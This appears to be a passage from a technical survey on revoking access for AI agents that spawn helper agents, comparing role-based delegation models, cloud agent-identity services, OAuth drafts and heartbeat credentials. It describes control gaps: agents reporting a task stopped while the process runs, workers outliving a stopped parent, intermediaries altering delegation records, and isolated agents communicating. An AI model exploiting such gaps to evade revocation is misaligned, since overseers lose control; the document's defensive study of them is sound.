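If the agents are modelled as sessions, an administrator can stop all 16 at once by deleting the root agent's membership, as long as the system also closes open sessions. Ending only M1's session stops M1 if it cannot open another one in the root agent's name. RBAC96 does not record which session started which, so the system cannot find M1's four workers. It could find them if each session stored a parent identifier, as in OpenCode.

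With copied credentials, the record lists one holder when there are 16. To stop M1 and its workers, the administrator has to cancel the credential for everyone and issue a new one to the root agent and the ten others that should continue. Any of these could pass the new credential back to M1. The log doesn't help either, because it records every action as the root agent's. Reid and colleagues list shared credentials as one reason an organisation may be unable to trace an agent's action to a responsible person.

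Expiry is the only mechanism that works equally well here, because every copy of a credential expires at the same moment. This disables trustworthy copies along with compromised ones, so a short lifetime interrupts all 16 agents unless the root agent renews the credential and redistributes it.

### Weak and strong revocation of a parent

Workers may not need everything that their manager can do. *Agent-Native Applications* recommends giving a sub-agent only the tools and data that its task requires. Suppose, then, that M1 has PE1 but delegates only E1, the junior role, to W1. An administrator who wants to stop M1 has several options. The first four requests follow URA97's definitions, and the last follows RDM2000's:

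| Request | M1 afterwards | W1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly revoke M1 from PE1 | Has neither PE1 nor E1 | Keeps E1 |
| Strongly revoke M1 from PE1 | Has neither PE1 nor E1 | Keeps E1 |
| Weakly revoke M1 from E1 | Keeps PE1, and E1 through it | Keeps E1 |
| Strongly revoke M1 from E1 | Has neither PE1 nor E1 | Keeps E1 |
| Weakly revoke M1 from PE1 with a cascade | Has neither PE1 nor E1 | Loses E1 |

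Strong revocation follows the role hierarchy for one user, while a cascade follows delegations from one user to the next. An operator who takes "strong" to mean "this agent and everything below it" would therefore leave W1 running with an engineer's permissions. Strong revocation in RBDM1 extends down the hierarchy to junior roles, including E1, but it too applies only to M1's own memberships.

If M2 also delegated PE1 to W1, an administrator would need a strong revocation to take E1's permissions away from W1, just as with a person who holds both roles.

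### Which rules carry over

The example supports the following judgements for agents that have their own identities:

| Rule | Judgement | Reason or added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Carries over | It works even if every other agent has stopped |
| Cascade from the delegator | Carries over | Each helper's access serves its parent's task |
| Weak and strong revocation | Carries over | It applies only to one agent's own roles |
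| Any original member may revoke | Needs an assumption | A person or permanent service is an original member |
| Anyone earlier in the path may revoke | Needs an assumption | An agent higher in the tree is still running |
| Recipient belongs to another role | Needs an assumption | Every new agent receives a base role |
| Limit on depth | Needs an assumption | Something else limits the number of helpers |
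| Takeover after a non-cascading revocation | Needs an assumption | The system stores each agent's original depth |
| Only the delegator may revoke | Fails | Nobody can revoke after the parent stops |
| Grants survive the grantor's removal | Fails for delegations | It leaves 15 of the 16 holders in place |

Cascading revocation is a better default for agents than for people. A person who loses a role because of a colleague's misconduct may have done nothing wrong and may wait days to get it back, while an operator can restart an agent in seconds. But cascading can leave the design inconsistent if a worker agent loses access halfway through a change.

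Some recent papers conclude that role-based control does not suit agents at all. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) objects that RBAC has no built-in support for transitive delegation, in which a recipient delegates in turn. This is true of RBAC96, but RDM2000 added such delegation in 2001. The paper also objects that RBAC cannot express a rule that lets an agent open a dataset only when it acts for a particular user in a particular workflow. This objection is harder to answer, because RDM2000 records who delegated the role, but its access check uses only the active role and its permissions.

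*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Its example is a support-assistant role that covers every customer and ticket, although the right permissions for an action depend on the customer and ticket involved. The paper considers capabilities a better match for sub-agents. Each capability is a reference that grants limited access to a particular object. Coarse roles also make revocation less precise, because an administrator who wants to stop W1 from accessing one file has to remove W1's whole role or change the role for everyone who has it.

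The example also gives each agent exactly one parent. *VERA* (2026), a proposal for revocation in agent systems that cross organisations, describes agents with several parents, such as a specialist that more than one coordinating agent uses. The delegations then form a graph in which separate chains can lead to the same agent, so the revoker has to specify which delegation to remove. RDM2000 would reject the second delegation to such a specialist. RBDM1's approach, in which each delegator withdraws only its own delegation, fits better.

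### Losing a role and stopping a process

Taking PE1 away from M1 does not stop M1, and stopping M1 does not take PE1 away:

| | M1's process is running | M1's process has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| M1 still has PE1 | Normal work continues | A resumed process, or anyone with M1's credential, could use the role |
| M1 has lost PE1 | M1 keeps its other roles and any data it has read | Work that M1 handed to others may continue |

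An operator may also be wrong about whether the process has stopped. Li and colleagues found in their tests of coding agents that a task's identifier refers to a wrapper around the process, so the agent can report that a task has stopped while the process itself keeps running.

Even after a process has really ended, work it started may continue. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

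In their experiments with simulated late actions, cancelling the task did not stop an action the agent had already scheduled, and neither did ending the authority only in the system's central record. The action failed when the system also placed a barrier at the point where the action would take effect. In the role models, changing the central record corresponds to deleting a pair from UA. The barrier corresponds to checking membership at every request, which RDM2000's access rule does not do.

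Reid and colleagues deal with the opposite problem, in which an operator stops a supervising agent and its sub-agents continue unnoticed. They recommend recursive shutdown, in which the supervisor signals its sub-agents to stop. A supervisor that has crashed cannot send this signal, so they also recommend limiting each agent's lifetime.

Recursive shutdown follows the record of which agent started which, while a cascade follows the record of delegations. Both reach the same agents in the 16-agent example, but they can differ elsewhere. If M1 delegates PE1 to an agent that somebody else started, a cascade from M1 will reach that agent but a shutdown from M1 will not. If M1 starts a helper without giving it a role, only the shutdown will reach it. L3M keeps the reach of the two the same by placing each child's grant within its parent's and retiring all of an agent's descendants along with it.

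Stopping everything below an agent can also stop legitimate work. Zhu and Wang consider a remote worker that serves two independent authorities, one of which an operator has revoked. Ending the worker would interrupt its work for the other authority, but if it continued unchanged, it could finish actions that only the revoked authority had permitted. They therefore require the worker to switch explicitly to the authority that remains valid. A role system could do the same if each session recorded the delegation under which the agent was acting.

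Work on how one program acts for another predates the role models, and Barka and Sandhu mention two early treatments. In 1990, Gasser and McDermott defined delegation from a user to a machine as authorising a system to access remote resources on the user's behalf. They observed that the user may log in under a more limited identity to restrict what the process can do, which resembles opening a session with only a junior role active. In 1991, Varadharajan, Allen and Black studied delegation between processes. They saw the central problem as verifying that an object claiming to act for another has the authority to do so. A copied credential is not enough to verify this, because it shows only that its holder has the credential.

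Nagaratnam (1998), in *Revocation*, describes a protocol for distributed objects that also covers withdrawing a delegation. Each delegation certificate contains an identifier and the address of a delegation server. When a service at the end of a chain first sees a certificate, it asks the initiator's delegation server whether the certificate is still valid. The service also registers to be notified of any later revocation, unless the delegation covers only a single request. The agents in the middle of the chain do not need to be notified.

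In the example, a design database that receives a request from W1 would check with the root agent's delegation server. This check would still work after M1 had stopped, provided that the server ran separately from the agents and kept M1's delegations on record. Nagaratnam also lets a delegator make a delegation non-revocable to avoid the overhead of these checks. If M1 chose that option for W1, the database would keep accepting W1's requests after a revocation, and an operator would have to stop W1's process.

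## How present agent systems withdraw a spawned agent's access

The agent systems documented in 2025 and 2026 mostly give each agent its own identity, so an operator can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others. They differ more on whether they link a spawned agent to its parent. The large cloud services link an agent to a template or a human user, while links between agents appear mainly in draft standards and research prototypes.

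The OpenID Foundation's *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) introduced a whitepaper on how to authenticate and authorise agents while keeping someone accountable for them. The whitepaper covers the problem of revoking access when each agent in a chain can narrow a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer. According to Parakhin's *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), the whitepaper describes this problem as "largely unsolved".

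### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft Entra Agent ID creates agent identities from a template called a blueprint. In Microsoft's example, a company has three sales assistants for different kinds of customer. Each has its own identity, but all three come from one blueprint, so an administrator can disable them together or withdraw a permission from all of them.

Microsoft calls these identities the blueprint's children, but another agent did not necessarily start them. In the 16-agent example, manager M1 and its worker W1 might come from the same blueprint, which would make them siblings in Entra. If they came from different blueprints, deleting M1's blueprint would not delete W1. According to Microsoft, the blueprint's management page lists its agent identities, its technical owners and the sponsors who are accountable for the agents' purpose.

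In Microsoft's system, people with the Agent ID Administrator role can disable a single agent identity or a whole blueprint. Disabling leaves everything in the directory, whereas deleting a blueprint also deletes its child identities, though an administrator can restore them within 30 days. For wider incidents, Microsoft offers policies that stop whole categories of agents from obtaining tokens, although people can still create new agents. These controls apply when an agent requests a token, so an agent could keep using a token it already holds for as long as other services accept it.

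Each Entra agent has its own identity but relies on its blueprint's credentials. In its tests, Compass Security (2026) could add credentials only to the blueprint, which then obtains a token for a particular child identity. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can therefore reach every identity made from it. An administrator can disable M1 alone, but an intruder with the blueprint's credential can still reach the other identities made from that blueprint.

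Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity gives each agent a unique identity in a central directory. AWS automatically creates an identity for each AgentCore runtime, the environment that hosts an agent. Helper agents that a root agent starts inside its own runtime would presumably share the runtime's identity unless a developer created more identities.

Since April 2026, developers have been able to exchange a user's access token for a narrower one that carries both the user's identity and the agent's, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026). A service that receives the token can tell that the root agent is acting for Bob. If W1 is acting for M1, though, the token would identify Bob and W1 but not M1.

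### Drafts for delegation between agents

Much of the standards work builds on OAuth 2.0, a framework in which a program receives a token limited to stated operations. An extension called token exchange lets the program trade that token for a new one, which can contain an "act" claim that names the current actor and, nested inside it, earlier actors.

Several Internet-Drafts, which are proposals submitted to the IETF standards body, would extend this to agents. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026) lets a person delegate narrowed credentials to agents that have short-lived keys. Each token covers specific operations and resources, and the draft lists real-time cascading revocation as a feature. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds an ordered record of the full delegation history, because the act claim captures only who each actor was.

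Such a list corresponds to RDM2000's Path function, since it leads from W1 back through M1 to the root agent. A cascading revocation goes in the opposite direction. To revoke M1 and everything below it, an operator has to find every token with M1 in its history, including tokens that no service has seen yet. The issuer could keep an index of these tokens, or each service could check every entry in an arriving token's list for revocation.

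A cascade also starts only after a revocation. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) deals with an agent whose credential is still valid although an agent above it has become less trustworthy. Barka and Sandhu's cascade would not start in this case, because the delegator still has the role. In *Agent-ZTA*'s scheme, a security event at either end of a delegation can affect the other end.

Zhu and Wang note that cancellation is only a request in both the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other.

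### Credentials that depend on a running parent

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, reverses the usual arrangement. Instead of sending a message to end a helper's access, the parent has to keep sending signed messages, called heartbeats, to maintain it. The protocol, HBHC, works as follows:

1. The parent derives a key for the child and issues a credential tied to the parent's own heartbeat key.
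2. At a fixed interval, the parent signs a heartbeat containing the number of the current period.
3. When the child calls a tool, it signs the tool's random challenge together with a recent heartbeat.
4. The tool checks the heartbeat's age, both signatures and the tie to the parent. It needs only a stored public key and its own clock.

If the parent stops, the child's access ends within the maximum heartbeat age plus one interval and any clock error. With the recommended interval of 10 seconds and a maximum age of 30 seconds, that is at most 40 seconds plus the clock error.

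The protocol treats a revoked parent the same as one that has crashed or finished. If M1 hands out its four components and stops, its workers lose access within the same 40 seconds, however useful their work is. M1 could sign heartbeats in advance, but its workers would then also keep access longer after a revocation.

A parent can revoke one child's access by no longer sending it heartbeats. However, all of a parent's children use the same heartbeat, so a sibling could forward it to the excluded child, and the published check would accept it.

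That check also examines only the immediate parent's heartbeat. If the root agent stopped while M1 kept running, M1 could keep signing heartbeats for W1. The cascade would work as described only if a tool checked every level, which Deochake implies elsewhere by saying that the number of signatures to verify grows with depth.

### Four systems compared

In this table, "not specified" means that the cited documentation gives no answer for an agent that another agent started.

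| Question | Entra Agent ID | AgentCore Identity | *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* | HBHC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a child agent get its own identity? | Yes, if someone creates one from a blueprint | Yes, if it has its own directory entry or runtime | Agents have their own short-lived keys | Yes, with a key derived from the parent's |
| Is the delegator recorded? | Blueprint, owners and sponsors; parent agent not specified | User; parent agent not specified | Audit chain; contents not specified | Yes, through the parent's heartbeat key |
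| Who may revoke? | An Agent ID Administrator | Not specified | Not specified | The parent, or an operator who stops it |
| Does revocation reach descendants? | It reaches the blueprint's identities; spawned agents not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| How soon does access stop? | Not specified | Not specified | "Real-time" | Within 40 seconds, plus clock error |

Entra's rule on who may revoke resembles URA97's, because an administrator can revoke an agent's access regardless of who started the agent. HBHC is closer to the grant-dependent rule, but it avoids that rule's failure when the parent has stopped, because the spawned agent loses its access when the parent stops.

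### Roles and scoped tokens

Entra uses roles mainly for the people who manage agents. For example, Agent ID Administrator is an administrative role in the ARBAC97 sense. Agents receive permissions through their identities and blueprints. Withdrawing a permission from all sales-assistant agents through their blueprint resembles removing it from a role in PRA97. Unlike a role, a blueprint also creates identities and holds their credential.

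Callers can reach an agent's runtime in AgentCore with AWS credentials, which may come from a role session, or with a bearer token, but a single runtime cannot accept both. The OAuth drafts and HBHC use scoped tokens or credentials and have no role hierarchy.

The role models' forms of revocation therefore only partly apply to tokens. Cascading revocation applies because it follows delegations, and tokens are delegated too. Strong revocation has no direct equivalent because there are no senior roles to remove. The problem it solves can still occur, though. If W1 has two tokens for the same design file, W1 keeps its access after one is revoked.

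In RBAC96, when an administrator deletes a permission from the role PE1, this changes what all 16 agents may do, provided that the system checks PA at each request. But a scoped token may carry a copy of the permission made when the token was issued. The administrator then has to find and cancel the tokens or wait for them to expire.

The identity service Descope, for example, lets an operator revoke such grants by user, agent client, consent or resource. Naming only a user revokes all of that user's agent grants on every server. These filters do not follow a delegation chain, so an operator removing M1 and its four workers would need some other way to identify all five agents.

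### Timing a revocation down a hierarchy

Deochake tested HBHC with one root agent, 3 coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers, 49 agents in four levels. After he killed the root, all the others lost access within the calculated limit of 20 seconds:

| Level below the root | Agents | Longest time until denial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16.0 seconds |
| 2 | 15 | 16.0 seconds |
| 3 | 30 | 15.4 seconds |

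The delay did not grow with depth. This is consistent with a check of every level, because delays would add up if each agent stopped sending heartbeats only after losing its own access. In a smaller test with three levels, the grandchild lost access after 8.16 seconds. Deochake counts this as a pass, although the stated limit was 8 seconds.

A separate test compared HBHC with ordinary OAuth tokens valid for an hour. Five workers running on GPT-4o-mini called tools continuously while Deochake killed their parent. With HBHC they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. With OAuth they made 175 in the 44.7 seconds he observed, and at that rate would have made about 14,000 before the tokens expired. Each worker made about 0.8 calls a second in both cases, a rate at which the 15 helpers in the 16-agent example could make about 480 calls in a 40-second window.

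Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, calculated by dividing a token lifetime of 3,600 seconds by 40 seconds. This baseline assumes that nobody cancels the token or checks it with the issuer, so it reflects the token's lifetime more than OAuth's ability to revoke access. Compared with certificates that last five minutes, the improvement is 7.5-fold by the same calculation.

The shorter window makes access depend on reliable delivery of heartbeats. In a simulation with 100 child agents, losing 10 per cent of heartbeats caused 0.15 per cent of legitimate attempts to fail. An interruption of 40 seconds would stop every child agent. The time an operator needs to notice misconduct adds to all these delays.

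### When the message arrives but access continues

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied revocation at tool gateways, the programs that decide whether an agent's call may go through. They divide it into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender queues a message.
3. A receiver acknowledges it.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing calls.
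6. No forbidden action takes effect during a stated period.

Deleting a pair from UA corresponds only to the first stage. To show that the fourth stage is not enough either, the researchers set up eight gateways on a network of 16 machines, with two receivers that each served four gateways. In the fault condition, one receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation but could not forward it, and 112 of 225 calls then took effect in every round. No calls took effect when delivery worked or after the researchers repaired the fault.

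The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the disconnected gateways, so that number does not estimate how often revocation fails. The experiment shows that an administrator who relies on the receiver's acknowledgement can report success while half the gateways still accept the agent.

They repeated the test with a working agent on ten file and database tasks. When the revocation reached the gateway, the agent made 31 further calls across all runs, and every one failed. When the revocation did not reach the gateway, the agent made 344 calls and changed files or database records 145 times. The agent succeeded in only 4 of 60 runs, so the result is more about attempted actions than useful work.

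*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports that a single broker that checked for revocations every five seconds took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at most, to refuse all requests after a revocation.

### Limiting operations instead of time

Parakhin simulated four ways of ending access. Under eager revocation, the authority notifies every agent immediately. Under lazy revocation, agents check their status at intervals, which differs from RDM2000's check at activation. A lease expires after a fixed time, and a count-limited credential expires after a fixed number of operations. The figures are average numbers of operations after revocation:

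| Method | One agent, 100 operations per time step | Chain of three slower agents |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 500 | 14.9 |
| Lazy | 2,400 | 35.3 |
| Lease | 6,000 | 29.9 |
| Count limit | 50 | 32.3 |

For the single fast agent, a lease of 60 steps allowed 120 times as much misuse as a limit of 50 operations. Parakhin calls this the central result, but in the chain the operation limit did slightly worse than the lease.

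This is because each agent in the chain acted on about half the steps, so a budget of 60 operations lasted roughly as long as the 120-step lease. Revocation came at step 100, when the budget and the lease had both nearly run out. If the credentials had been new, either method would have allowed about 180 operations across the three agents. A count limit helps only when an agent would otherwise exceed it before its lease ends.

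The limit also applies to each credential separately, so if all 16 agents in the earlier example had a budget of 50, they could together perform up to 800 operations after a revocation.

### Which agents lose access

*VERA* tests which agents should lose access, not how quickly they lose it. An agent keeps its authority if at least one unbroken chain of delegations links it to a trusted root, as in the simpler rule for Bob and his two delegators.

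The test replayed 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for combining agents. In each of 320 cases where an agent had a second valid parent, a cascade that treated the delegations as a tree wrongly removed the agent, while VERA's rule kept it. A cascade confined to one organisation failed to remove agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed into another organisation.

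Simultaneous revocations must be evaluated together. Suppose M1 and M2 have both delegated to W1, and an operator revokes both delegations at once. If the system evaluates each revocation separately, W1 keeps its access because the other delegation still appears to support it. In randomly generated graphs, separate evaluation left at least one agent with access it should have lost in about 21 per cent of cases.

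### Whether the delegation record is complete

Every cascading revocation depends on the record of delegations. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that OAuth has no common rules for preserving, extending or checking a delegation path across successive exchanges, so one service may keep the earlier actors while the next drops them. To protect confidential relationships, some of the formats they propose disclose only part of the chain or only the current actor. A service that sees such a token cannot tell on its own whether a revoked agent was involved.

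An intermediary agent may also change the record. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) describes a simulated healthcare reimbursement process with four parties, in which the authorisation checks rejected 14 of 15 kinds of attack. In a separate test, however, an authorised intermediary with the shared signing key could alter the authority it passed on and produce valid evidence for the altered version. With a shared key, the signature does not show which agent approved the record.

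VERA lets a verifier detect missing delegations. The organisation that runs an agent signs a list of all the delegations the agent has accepted, and a separate signed list names every agent with authority. The prototype rejected all 260 attempts to leave out a delegation. The method assumes that organisations do not sign contradictory lists, and it covers only reported delegations.

Agents may also have contacts that no such list contains. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. Communication is not delegation, but an agent that can reach another could ask it to do a task or pass it a credential. A cascading revocation would not reach the second agent, because the delegation record would show no link between the two.
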